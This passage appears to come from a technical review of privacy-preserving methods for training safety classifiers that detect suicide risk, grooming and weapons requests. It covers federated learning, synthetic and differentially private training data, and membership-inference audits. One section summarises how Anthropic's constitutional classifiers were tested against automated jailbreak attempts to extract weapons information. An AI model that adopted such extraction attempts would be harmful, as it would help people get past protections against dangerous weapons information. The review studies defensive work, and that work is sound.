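The hardware has had serious failures. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some that were fully updated. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and also control the operating system. This would be hard for a stranger, but a data centre's owner could do it, and the hardware is meant to protect data from the owner.

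Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation to support the company's current protection. An attacker with that secret can forge attestations for any version of the chip's firmware. A phone that accepted a forged attestation could send a private conversation to an unprotected machine.

### A test on grooming chats

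Chehbouni and colleagues tested whether a model trained with federated learning could detect grooming while a chat was still going on. They used PANC, whose grooming examples come from adult decoys. The dataset's creators had split each grooming chat into segments of up to 150 messages, and 9% of the training segments were grooming.

On each simulated phone, BERT, a small public language model, turned every segment into 768 numbers. The researchers froze BERT and trained only a logistic regression on those numbers. The updates are therefore tiny and don't include the inner gradients that TIGER needs.

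Most users never talk to a groomer, so most phones hold no examples of grooming and would push the model towards classifying everything as harmless. To counter this, the researchers gave every client the same starter set of ten grooming and ten harmless segments. The main version had 10,000 clients and ran for 100 rounds, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round.

The finished classifier read each chat through a moving window of 50 messages and raised a warning when it classified at least five of the last ten windows as grooming. The researchers scored it by F1 alone and by F1 multiplied by a speed score, which is 1 for a warning at the first message and 0.5 for one after the median number of messages per user.

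| Training method | F1 | Latency-weighted F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter data only | 0.50 | 0.48 | 98% | 24% |
| Central | 0.75 | 0.63 | 95% | 7% |
| Federated, no noise | 0.82 | 0.64 | 85% | 3% |
| Federated, noise on updates | 0.81 | 0.63 | 86% | 3% |
| Federated, noise in local training | 0.77 | 0.61 | 86% | 4% |
| Federated, noise on text representation | 0.73 | 0.52 | 64% | 2% |

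The results that seem to favor federated training over central training compare models that made different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers set both models to a 1% false-positive rate, central training had the higher F1 (0.85 against 0.83) and caught 83% of the grooming chats, compared with 78% for federated training. The federated model still scored slightly higher on the latency-weighted measure, at 0.61 against 0.59. The researchers didn't report results for the noisy versions at a matched false-positive rate.

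The choice of a simple model may have reduced performance more than federated training did. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an earlier classifier, trained centrally by adjusting all of BERT's weights, that reached a latency-weighted F1 of 0.81. They considered adjusting all the weights too demanding across so many clients.

The three noisy versions offer very different protection:

- **Noise on updates.** The server adds noise after averaging. The epsilon of 1 is a total for the whole training run and covers everything on one client. But users must trust the server, which receives their updates before it adds the noise.
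- **Noise in local training.** Each phone uses DP-SGD, so the server receives only noisy updates. The epsilon of 1 covers one segment and one round of participation. A client in this experiment took part in about ten rounds on average, and simple addition would give a total of 10.
- **Noise on the text representation.** Each phone adds noise to the 768 numbers before training, so users need to trust only the software on their own phone. The setting of 20 isn't an epsilon at all, because the protection weakens as two texts become more different. An attacker could still match 34% of the noisy representations to the originals. At a stricter setting of 10, the latency-weighted F1 collapsed to 0.06.

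Adding noise to the updates barely reduced performance, which is encouraging, but the clients were simulated. Because harmless examples were scarce, the researchers gave each client without a grooming chat 11 harmless ones from a pool of about 15,000. With 10,000 clients, each harmless chat must have appeared on about seven of them on average. If the version with noise on updates used clients built this way, its privacy guarantee covered a simulated phone but not the people in a chat, because their words were also on other phones.

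The starter data came from the same dataset as the private data and the test data. A real developer's public examples would probably resemble users' chats much less. The decoy problem also remains, since none of the grooming chats involved a real child. If one chat in a thousand were grooming, only about one in 36 warnings from the version with noise added to its updates would be correct.

### Who labels a chat on a child's phone?

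Federated learning needs labels on the phone, and Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that users could supply them by reporting grooming. But as the researchers acknowledge, victims often trust the abuser and may not realise that they are being manipulated. If the software treats every unreported chat as harmless, it will mislabel those cases and train the classifier to miss the most successful groomers.

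Another option is to train a first model on the chats of convicted offenders, then ask users whether its warnings are right. But a child who trusts the groomer would dismiss a correct warning. Conviction data could also teach the model to associate the speech of over-policed groups with abuse. Sending flagged chats to a parent or social worker might produce better labels, but it would expose the child's private messages, and in some families the parent is the abuser.

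Helplines largely avoid this problem because their counsellors already read the conversations and can label them. For phones, a larger model inside trusted hardware could do the labelling. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a live Google system that processes users' data in such hardware and releases only noisy statistics. But if no person can check the labels, the new classifier will learn the larger model's mistakes.

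### What companies run today

Several companies now run safety classifiers on phones, but these classifiers may be trained elsewhere. WhatsApp began a limited test of Scam Alert in August 2026. The classifier checks messages from unknown senders on the user's phone, and Meta receives only approximate counts of warnings and of users' responses (Meta, 2026). But Meta trained the model on patterns from scam conversations that users had reported, so the training data did leave their phones. The company publishes a record of every model version before release and prevents its servers from choosing which version each user gets. A federated system could use the same precautions to guard against a server that sends a doctored model to a particular user.

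Google Messages uses federated technology to improve Smart Reply and other suggestions. Its scam detection also runs on the phone and, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, is available in more than 20 countries. But Google may briefly process unencrypted messages and use signals from them to improve its spam models. The company told The Stack that only messages users had flagged as scams went to its servers for training.

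The closest public project to federated safety training is Mozilla.ai's fed-phish-guard. *Federate Phishing Detection* describes how the project trains a classifier to detect dangerous web links without pooling people's browsing data. None of these systems uses federated training to detect suicide risk or grooming.

Scam Alert has a labelling problem similar to the one in grooming detection. A user who thinks a warning is wrong can mark the chat as trusted, and Meta uses the number of these responses to estimate the false-positive rate. But a user who believes a scammer may do the same, and a correct warning will then count as a false alarm.

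## Can conversations written from expert rules replace real ones?

A developer can train a useful safety classifier without private conversations by having a language model write examples from an expert-written definition. But in the few direct comparisons, classifiers trained only on invented text did worse than those trained on real text resembling the test data. Invented expressions of distress tend to vary less than real ones, and developers sometimes deliberately leave out figurative language.

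### From a definition to a classifier

The method has four steps:

1. Experts define the harm and describe harmless conversations that could be mistaken for it.
2. A language model writes conversations of both kinds.
3. Experts read a sample and correct the definition or the model's instructions.
4. The developer trains a classifier on the labelled conversations.

The harmless look-alikes, or near misses, matter as much as the positives. If every invented positive contains the word "death" and no harmless example does, the classifier can score perfectly by detecting that word, but it would then flag people who are grieving.

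This approach also removes the privacy risks of training. Dana's message can't leak from a classifier that wasn't trained on it, even if the developer publishes the weights. The developer can also generate as many positive examples as needed, so their rarity in real conversations is no longer a problem.

### MindGuard

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of this kind for Sword Health, a digital health company. They worked with psychologists to define three categories for a user's message: safe, self-harm and harm to others. The last two are separate because clinicians' duties differ between them, and clinicians may have to report abuse or a threat to another person. The safe category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work".

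The team wrote roughly 300 scenarios with advice from clinicians. Each one specified a patient's background, way of talking and path through the conversation, such as gradual escalation or lasting ambiguity. GLM-4.6 played the patient, and another model, which had no access to the scenario, played an AI therapist.

GLM-4.6 then labelled each patient message five times, with the whole conversation as context so that it could use later messages to interpret earlier hints. The researchers kept the majority label. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 38% of them unsafe, which they used to train 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of an existing safety classifier.

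Ten licensed psychologists played seven types of patient in 25-minute chats with an AI therapist, so the test conversations didn't come from real patients either. Three other psychologists labelled each patient message in light of what came before it. The test set has 67 conversations and 1,134 patient messages, of which 3.7% are unsafe.

| Classifier | AUC | False-positive rate at 90% recall | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
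|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| MindGuard, 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| MindGuard, 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |

At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard model raised about 34 false alarms on this test, compared with about 72 for the best general-purpose classifier. If one message in a thousand were unsafe, most alarms from either model would be false, with about one in 35 correct for MindGuard and one in 74 for the general-purpose classifier.

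The test also has only about 42 unsafe messages, so the difference between 90% and 95% recall is about two messages. The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages, but they disagreed on about 64, which is more than the number of unsafe messages.

Farinhas and colleagues also ran 725 simulated conversations in which a model playing a patient introduced a crisis partway through. When GLM-4.6 acted as the therapist alone, it carried on without a safety response in 25.1% of them. Adding the smaller MindGuard model cut this to 7.6%, a reduction of 70%, compared with a 44% reduction for the best general-purpose classifier. But GLM-4.6 had also written the patients' lines and the labels in MindGuard's training data, and it judged the results. MindGuard may have benefited from being tested on text similar to its training data.

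The psychologists' role-play is better evidence, since people wrote the patients' messages. The psychologists have presumably met many real patients, but role-play can still differ from real conversations in ways that affect a classifier. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) compared grooming chats with real victims, with police officers and with decoys. Both the share of coded language and the models' performance differed between the groups.

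### Weapons classifiers built from written rules

The largest published tests of rule-based training concern weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to stop people from extracting dangerous weapons information from Claude. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

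A model without the usual safety training wrote questions and answers covering the list, and another model filtered out refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples to vary them. They also added harmless conversations, which they collected from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

The first version was hard to trick but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers then greatly expanded the list of harmless content, added more variation and reset the thresholds. Under the original weapons rules, the improved method refused about 1.7% of traffic. A version for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The system blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers.

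Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the share of flagged traffic to 0.05%. They still trained on invented data, but they also had the classifiers assess each answer together with the question and use the main model's internal calculations, so the invented data can't explain all of the improvement. Both teams also set their thresholds using real conversations from WildChat, because they needed ordinary traffic to measure how often the classifiers would raise false alarms.

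These results may not carry over to suicide or grooming. Experts can list the technical content that largely determines whether an answer helps someone make a weapon, but suicidal intent is a state of mind that the writer of a message may only hint at.

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is closer to the crisis problem in that neither side could share its best data. According to Anthropic, the agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude, NNSA staff wrote a list of warning signs that they could legally share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of test prompts, and the agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. The two sides repeated this process to improve the classifier.

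FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that they also served as training data, whereas Anthropic describes using them only for testing. A crisis charity and a chatbot company could work the same way, with the charity supplying warning signs instead of its callers' messages.

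The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 would be harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic recognised them as harmless only after another system had summarised groups of flagged conversations.

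### Giving the model the rules directly

A developer can skip the training examples and give a model the written definition each time it checks a conversation. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose, in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer can then change the definition without building a new dataset, so companies with different rules about fiction could use the same model.

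Custom policies are especially useful for harms that standard categories miss. *SafePro* (2026) tested classifiers on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected 50.5% of them using a custom policy, while a classifier with fixed categories detected 10.9%.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labelled 46.3% of test items correctly under every policy at once, a strict measure on which OpenAI's internal equivalent scored 52.2%. The company also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The report's self-harm scores measure how safely the model itself chats, so they don't show how well it labels other people's conversations.

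The only direct test on mental health conversations described here is MindGuard's. The larger model did slightly worse than Llama Guard, and the smaller one did very badly. But the test may be unfair to both models, because it ranked messages by the model's probability that each was unsafe. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tested the larger model on instructions for robots, found that the model's scores were so close to 1 that some verdicts changed from run to run. A developer who used the model's yes-or-no answers instead might get a more useful result, but couldn't adjust the threshold.

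These models are also slow and expensive to run on every message. For self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a model that reads the policy then reviews. Those small classifiers still need training data.

### Invented examples against real ones

MindGuard beat general-purpose classifiers, but its developers didn't train the same model on real conversations for comparison. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *SynSym* for symptoms of depression in social media posts. They had GPT-4o break each symptom into specific forms and write 18,254 short examples, then trained MentalBERT, the mental health language model that DP-CARE also used, on those examples.

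The table gives the F1 score averaged over symptoms. The last column shows GPT-4o labelling the posts directly, with no training examples.

| Test posts | Trained on real posts | Trained on invented text | Trained on invented text, then real posts | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsySym: Reddit, direct statements | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.808 |
| PRIMATE: Reddit, long stories | 0.643 | 0.557 | 0.650 | 0.567 |
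| D2S: Twitter, often figurative | 0.603 | 0.518 | 0.614 | 0.588 |

Kang and colleagues call the results for invented text comparable to those for real posts. That is fair for the first dataset but generous for the other two, especially as the invented set was about ten times as large as each real one. The D2S score also overstates how well the model trained only on invented text handles real tweets, because the researchers had a model rewrite the tweets in clearer, more clinical language before the test. The PRIMATE result is uncertain because, when a mental health professional relabelled some of its posts, the new labels agreed with the original ones barely more than chance would predict.

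In all three tests, asking GPT-4o directly worked better than training a small classifier on examples GPT-4o had invented. The small classifier is much cheaper to run, but a developer who can afford to run GPT-4o may not need invented training data.

Invented data did much better than real data from a different source from the test data. On PsySym, models trained on invented text scored 0.778, while those trained on the other two datasets scored 0.440 and 0.412. The comparison favours the invented text somewhat, since Kang and colleagues took their symptom definitions from PsySym. A developer whose only real examples are public posts from another site might still do better with invented ones.

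The expert check in this study did not reveal the gap. Two psychiatrists gave 300 invented examples average scores of 4.99 and 5.00 out of 5. They judged whether each example expressed the intended symptom, not whether someone in distress would write it that way, so this kind of check can catch wrong labels but can't show that the text is realistic.

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, tested how a change in writing style affects a self-harm detector. They trained the detector on posts from Reddit's suicide and teenagers' forums, and it caught 96% of the positives in a test set from the same forums. When a model paraphrased those test posts, the detector caught 70%. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, because at least one paraphrase left out the writer's statement that they felt alone.

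The detector's recall was only 36% on 20,000 entries from a company's chatbot logs. The published percentages imply that it caught 32 of 89 positives and raised 74 false alarms. Zhang and Ren then retrained it with harmless log entries that the first version had wrongly flagged. The new version caught 83 of the 89 and raised 18 false alarms. Zhang and Ren don't state whether they kept the added entries out of the test, so the results may overstate the improvement.

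This detector learned from human text and failed on model-written text, while a classifier trained on invented conversations has the opposite problem, because it must work on human text. The retraining result still suggests that developers could combine invented positives with real harmless conversations, which are plentiful and usually less sensitive than crisis conversations. But if all the harmless examples are real, the classifier may learn to recognise model-written text instead, so the developer also needs invented near misses, which are harmless conversations that resemble the positives.

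### What invented distress leaves out

Average emotional tone is fairly easy to imitate. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that invented mental health conversations broadly matched real ones in tone and structure. But the invented ones had a richer vocabulary, more hedging and much smaller emotional swings. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) also found that real therapy clients' emotions varied more than invented clients' did.

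In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared invented crisis chats with 2,478 real Crisis Text Line conversations in which Black texters discussed grief. The real texters moved directly from a negative emotion to a positive one in 14.9% of cases, compared with 10.3% for the invented texters. The real conversations divided almost evenly among five emotional courses, with 19 to 22% in each. When one model wrote the whole chat, 34% of chats followed a single course, a steady decline from high distress. When two models talked to each other, 64% of chats ended with the distress unresolved, partly because of the rule for ending the chat.

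A model labelled the emotions, and different prompts could have produced different chats, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The lack of variety is a more general problem. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) found that classifiers trained on generated text were more prone to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples that don't help with new ones. A crisis classifier trained on chats in which the person's mood declines steadily could miss someone who jokes between two alarming messages.

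Synthetic expressions of distress can be too vague or too explicit. Kang and colleagues found that models often avoided direct references to suicide and wrote softer phrases such as "I wish to disappear", so they asked for half of the examples in clinical language. They also left out figurative expressions, such as comparing one's thoughts to a sinking ship, because these might make the labels ambiguous. This made the data cleaner but removed the kind of hint that a crisis classifier most needs to learn. A less restricted model, like the one Anthropic used for its weapons classifiers, would avoid many refusals and euphemisms, but outside developers may not have access to one.

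Models can also stereotype the people they invent. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *NodeSyn* that generic characters often oversimplify marginalised groups. To avoid this, they have a model find published accounts of real harms and extract the groups and countries involved before it writes any queries. On some chatbots, the resulting queries caused up to five times as many failures as queries written by people. That makes them useful for testing chatbots, but difficult queries aren't necessarily realistic, and the team didn't train a classifier on them.

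Dialect can cause errors in the labels too. In Gong and colleagues' study, the model labelled a message in African American Language as hopeful because it mentioned a son who understood, although the writer was describing how alone they felt. If a developer also uses a model to label the training conversations, as in MindGuard, the classifier could learn to miss people who write in this dialect.

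The developers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, trained its suicide and self-harm guardrail on real usage data instead of invented examples (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026).

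## Can a model imitate real conversations without exposing them?

A language model can learn from real conversations and then write new ones to train a safety classifier. If the developer trains the model in the ordinary way, its output can reveal whose conversations it learned from. Differential privacy limits this leak. Imitations made with this protection have worked well for common kinds of text, such as reviews, but work less well for rare kinds. None of the experiments below used real crisis conversations with a chatbot.

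### Why an unprotected imitation leaks

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 1,000 crisis conversations and asks it for 10,000 more like them. The model can memorise conversations it was trained on and write near-copies of them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* therefore calls it a common and dangerous misconception that synthetic text is safe because it describes people who don't exist. Unlike a classifier, which outputs only a label, the model could write a message about a night vet with twins and the keys to a drug cabinet. Showing a model Dana's message and asking for something similar carries the same risk.

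### Training the generator with noise

One solution is to train the generator with DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence and adds noise. Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, used these steps:

1. Start with a language model that has never trained on the private texts.
2. Put a short tag in front of each private text to give its label.
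3. Use DP-SGD to train the model to write the text that follows each tag.
4. Choose a label, give the model its tag and let it write a new text. Repeat as often as needed.
5. Train the classifier on the new texts in the ordinary way.

Because of post-processing, the guarantee from step 3 covers everything that follows. The developer can generate more text, let annotators read it, share it or use it to try different settings without raising epsilon. The developer can also delete the generator afterwards so nobody can attack it.

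Several earlier studies seem to have got the first step wrong by using GPT-2, whose training data appear to have included the film reviews that the researchers were treating as private. Kurakin and colleagues therefore removed from their public training data any passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the test datasets. A chatbot company that trains its general models on users' conversations would need to check for the same overlap.

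They compared three ways of training a model with 8 billion weights: changing all the weights, adding about 20 million new ones with LoRA, and training only about 41,000 numbers placed in front of the input. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier on real test data. Every private method has an epsilon of 1.

| What the classifier trained on | Film reviews | Business reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
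| Real text, no privacy | 93.7% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Real text, with DP-SGD | 88.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Synthetic text, 8 billion weights trained | 79.1% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
| Synthetic text, 20 million weights trained | 90.0% | 95.5% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic text, 41,000 weights trained | 88.1% | 94.1% | 83.9% |

The total noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, so training all 8 billion adds about 20 times as much noise as training 20 million, which obscures the signal. But training only 41,000 numbers is too few to capture what the private texts are like. Without noise, training all the weights did better on film reviews than LoRA (93.2% against 91.6%).

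Synthetic text sometimes beat private training on the real text, which is surprising because a synthetic dataset has to protect people in every possible use, not just in one classifier. The likely reason is that the generator had learned from a huge amount of public text and passed some of that knowledge on. A simpler classifier with no public training gained much more, reaching 87.6% on film reviews with synthetic text, compared with 69.3% with private training on real text. A developer whose classifier is a large language model might gain less.

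These experiments used two labels and included no rare harms. *How to DP-fy Your Data* also advises that private training of a generator typically needs at least tens of thousands of privacy units. That would rule out most helplines if each caller counts as one unit. When a conversation belongs to several users, the survey recommends counting it towards each of them and limiting how many conversations any one person can contribute. In a grooming chat, this would protect the child's account as well as the adult's.

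### Google's safety classifier

Google used this approach in a product. *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) describes a safety classifier that checks the responses of a Google language model for mobile devices. The examples of unsafe content were highly sensitive, so the team generated a private synthetic version from internal data and trained the classifier on that. They could then filter the synthetic examples, add to them and mix them to improve the classifier.

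The case shows that a large company found the method practical, but it doesn't show how well the classifier worked. Google did not publish the classifier's accuracy, the epsilon, the privacy unit or the number of examples, and it did not compare the classifier with one trained on the original data. The classifier looks for inappropriate content in a model's answers, which is a different task from recognising a user in crisis.

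### Choosing invented texts by noisy votes

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the private texts only to choose among its inventions. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, call their version of this method Aug-PE:

1. Ask a language model to write many texts for each label.
2. Convert the private and invented texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
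3. For each private text, give one vote to the invented text closest to it.
4. Add random noise to every vote count.
5. Keep the invented texts with the highest counts and ask the model for variations on them.
6. Repeat the voting with the new texts.

Each private text adds only one vote per round, so moderate noise can hide it. The company that supplies the language model never receives a real conversation, as it would if raw text were sent to its model for cleaning. Aug-PE also uses less computing time. It needed as little as 27 GPU hours to produce 100,000 synthetic reviews with GPT-2 Large, compared with 1,771 for private training and generation.

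One test used 8,396 peer reviews of machine learning papers. At an epsilon of 1, a classifier trained on the real reviews with DP-SGD identified the reviewer's recommendation only 32.0% of the time, because it always predicted the most common one. Training on Aug-PE text from GPT-3.5 raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 50.8% for real text without privacy. But training on the first text GPT-3.5 generated, before any votes, gave 42.0%. The votes helped more with identifying the paper's research area, raising accuracy from 34.4% to 41.9%. Much of the success therefore came from GPT-3.5's earlier training, as it does when a model writes examples from expert rules.

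Aug-PE can't choose text that its generator never writes. On medical abstracts, Aug-PE with GPT-2 as the generator did worse than private training, probably because GPT-2 had little medical knowledge. If the generator turns every suicidal statement into a euphemism, the votes can't select a blunt one. *DP-RFT* (2026) is designed to remove this limit by using the noisy votes as a reward to train the generator.

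Xie and colleagues also treat the labels as public. That is harmless for restaurant reviews, but in a suicide dataset the label is one of the most private facts about a person. A developer could fix the number of synthetic positive examples in advance so that it doesn't depend on the number of real ones.

### What has followed since

Other researchers protect each word as the model writes it. *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) describes prompting an ordinary model with many private examples in parallel and combining the responses privately. Earlier systems of this kind produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels. The method in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) produced thousands of examples.

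This still took a lot of computation because the model has to process dozens of private texts to choose each word. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) cuts that computation at least eightfold. It limits only how much a private text changes the model's predictions, since the model's general knowledge of grammar needs no protection.

Newer methods often learn a private outline of the data first. *ACTG-ARL* summarises attributes such as topic, sentiment and length, then trains a model to write text that matches them. Wu (2025), in *Beyond billion-parameter burdens*, describes a generator that matches the data's mix of topics and is practical for developers with little computing power. Quality is still a concern. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports that DP-SGD often produces repetitive or incoherent text, and proposes private clustering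 with a different type of language model instead.

Google has continued to use synthetic data in its products. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes using synthetic data to improve both small and large language models for Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. But *How to DP-fy Your Data* concludes that private synthetic data is not yet widely used.

### How much still leaks

In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell from the synthetic text that a particular record was in the private data. In each round, they picked a target record and tossed a coin to decide whether it would replace another record in the dataset. They then generated synthetic text, and the attacker guessed whether the target had been included. They tested unusual records, records with rare labels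 and random records separately, because an average over everyone could hide a high risk to a few people.

The four datasets contained hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU laws. The researchers compared EPSVec and Aug-PE with a generator trained using DP-SGD. EPSVec steers an unchanged model using a noisy summary of the private texts. They ran each method without noise and at four privacy levels, with epsilons of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The attackers tried 32 signals, such as shared phrases and similarity of meaning.

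Ordinary training leaked badly. On unusual records, the best attack's AUC was 0.79 to 0.83 for three datasets and 0.64 for the discharge summaries. On those three datasets, attackers identified 34 to 61% of the training records while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others. Attackers who had only the synthetic text did nearly as well as those who could also run the generator. With noise, the best AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.65. For Aug-PE and EPSVec, it was around 0.6 with or without noise, probably because neither method trains the model on the private texts.

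The rare-label results matter most for a safety classifier, because its positive examples are rare. The table gives the best attack's AUC against the trained generator and, in brackets, the share of members it caught at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Records with rare labels | No noise | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about drug side effects | 0.86 (59%) | 0.59 (13%) | 0.58 (11%) |
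| Discharge summaries | 0.77 (28%) | 0.56 (8%) | 0.58 (3%) |
| EU laws | 0.64 (23%) | 0.57 (9%) | 0.57 (6%) |

The rare discharge summaries described patients with at least eight conditions. Without noise, these summaries were easier to detect than the records chosen for unusual wording and content. Adding noise removed most of the measurable risk to them.

An AUC above 0.5 is consistent with the privacy guarantee. Differential privacy sets the same upper limit on leakage for everyone, but leakage below that limit can vary from person to person. At an epsilon of 4, an attacker with a 5% false-positive rate could in theory identify about 98% of members. The most successful attack on the trained generator at that setting identified 18%.

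Some of the remaining leakage may not be real. Sun and colleagues reported the best of the 32 signals after seeing the answers, and each test had only about 50 members, so some signals would look effective by chance. At an epsilon of 0.5, they report that one attack caught 16% of members in the financial news. Even if we double epsilon because the test swaps one record for another, the privacy guarantee limits that rate to 13.6%. If the software added the noise correctly, chance must explain part of that result.

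The same problem affects their finding that a tenth of the records carried about 40% of the remaining leakage. They call this evidence suggestive because individual results varied in both directions. For the financial news, the share was 69% at an epsilon of 4 but only 28% at 0.5. Each calculation also covered only 19 to 36 records, so the top tenth was just two to four records. They compare the 40% with the 10% expected if every record leaked equally. But if nothing leaked and the scores were random errors following a bell curve, the top tenth would still hold about 44% of the total of the positive scores.

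A more direct comparison gives better evidence that protection is uneven. The researchers put unusual and random records in one pool and tested both against the same non-members. For the posts about drug side effects, at an epsilon of 4, the AUC was 0.13 higher for unusual records (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). At a false-positive rate of 5%, attackers identified 7% of the unusual members and 3% of the random ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

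A developer can't easily remove the vulnerable records in advance, because text length, unusual content, near-duplicates, rare phrases, and the number of names and figures did not reliably predict which records would leak. Sun and colleagues recommend testing every synthetic dataset before release.

### What the noise does to the language

In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) trained five language models on three collections, including one of Reddit posts about suicide and mental illness. The table compares the real posts with synthetic ones from the three models they discuss in detail. Grammar scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means fewer errors.

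| Reddit posts | Average length in tokens | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 142 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic, no noise | 144–153 | 0.54–0.59 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 1 | 62–84 | 0.44–0.53 |

The noise made these posts 43 to 57% shorter and their word pairs more repetitive. (The paper's abstract says that private text is at least 77% shorter, but the non-private text is 1.77 times as long, which makes the private text 44% shorter.) Someone writing about suicide may mention a plan or a means only once, in the middle of a long account of something else, and a post half as long has less room for that detail.

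A classifier can still be accurate when trained on poorly written synthetic text. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the cause of death from interviews in which people described how a relative or acquaintance had died. It was 89% accurate when trained on real interviews and 84 to 87% accurate when trained on synthetic ones at an epsilon of 1, although noise had made the synthetic interviews 48 to 83% shorter. A short, clumsy account can still include the symptoms that point to a cause.

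The result was very different for book summaries, where the classifier had to choose among 227 genres. Accuracy was 31 to 40% with synthetic summaries made without noise, but about 10% at an epsilon of 1. Detecting explicit suicidal intent may be more like the cause-of-death task, while recognising many kinds of veiled disclosure may be more like the genre task. Çano and Habernal didn't train a classifier on the synthetic suicide posts, so they didn't test this comparison.

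### Imitating conversations that stay on users' devices

A developer can also produce synthetic text without collecting the originals. *PrE-Text* (2024) applied noisy voting to text on users' devices. This can be slow, because each device may have to compare its text with thousands of candidates over many rounds.

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires each user to take part in only two short phases. In the first phase, each device converts its text into numbers that represent the meaning and assigns it to a group of similar texts. Two servers work out which groups are common without seeing the texts. In the second phase, users in the common groups contribute to a noisy average for each group, and software turns the averages into text. On four benchmarks, this synthetic text was about as useful as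 text from the best comparable method that collects the data centrally.

The privacy guarantee assumes that the two servers don't share information and that everyone follows the protocol. It also assumes one text per user, so people with months of conversations would need additional protection.

This approach could help with a major difficulty in federated learning, where only the user can read and label the conversations. Annotators could label the synthetic text instead. But this would work only if the harm appeared in the synthetic text, and grooming may be too rare to form a common group.

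### What happens to the rarest positives

A private generator learns what many people's conversations have in common, so it tends to lose whatever only a few people say. Suppose Aug-PE's noise typically changes each vote count by about 10. An invented message that resembles 200 real ones will still stand out, but the one closest to Dana's might get only one vote, and the noise would make it indistinguishable from thousands with none.

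Generating more text doesn't solve this, because most of the additional positive examples will repeat the common patterns that survived the noise. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' tests, generating six times as much synthetic text raised accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.7%.

Grouping similar texts first may help. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) found in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* that a generator produces worse text when it combines randomly chosen private examples, especially if they cover very different topics, and that clustering the examples first improved the results. But if only five people in the data disclose abuse in a particular way, their group is too small to hide any one of them without heavy noise.

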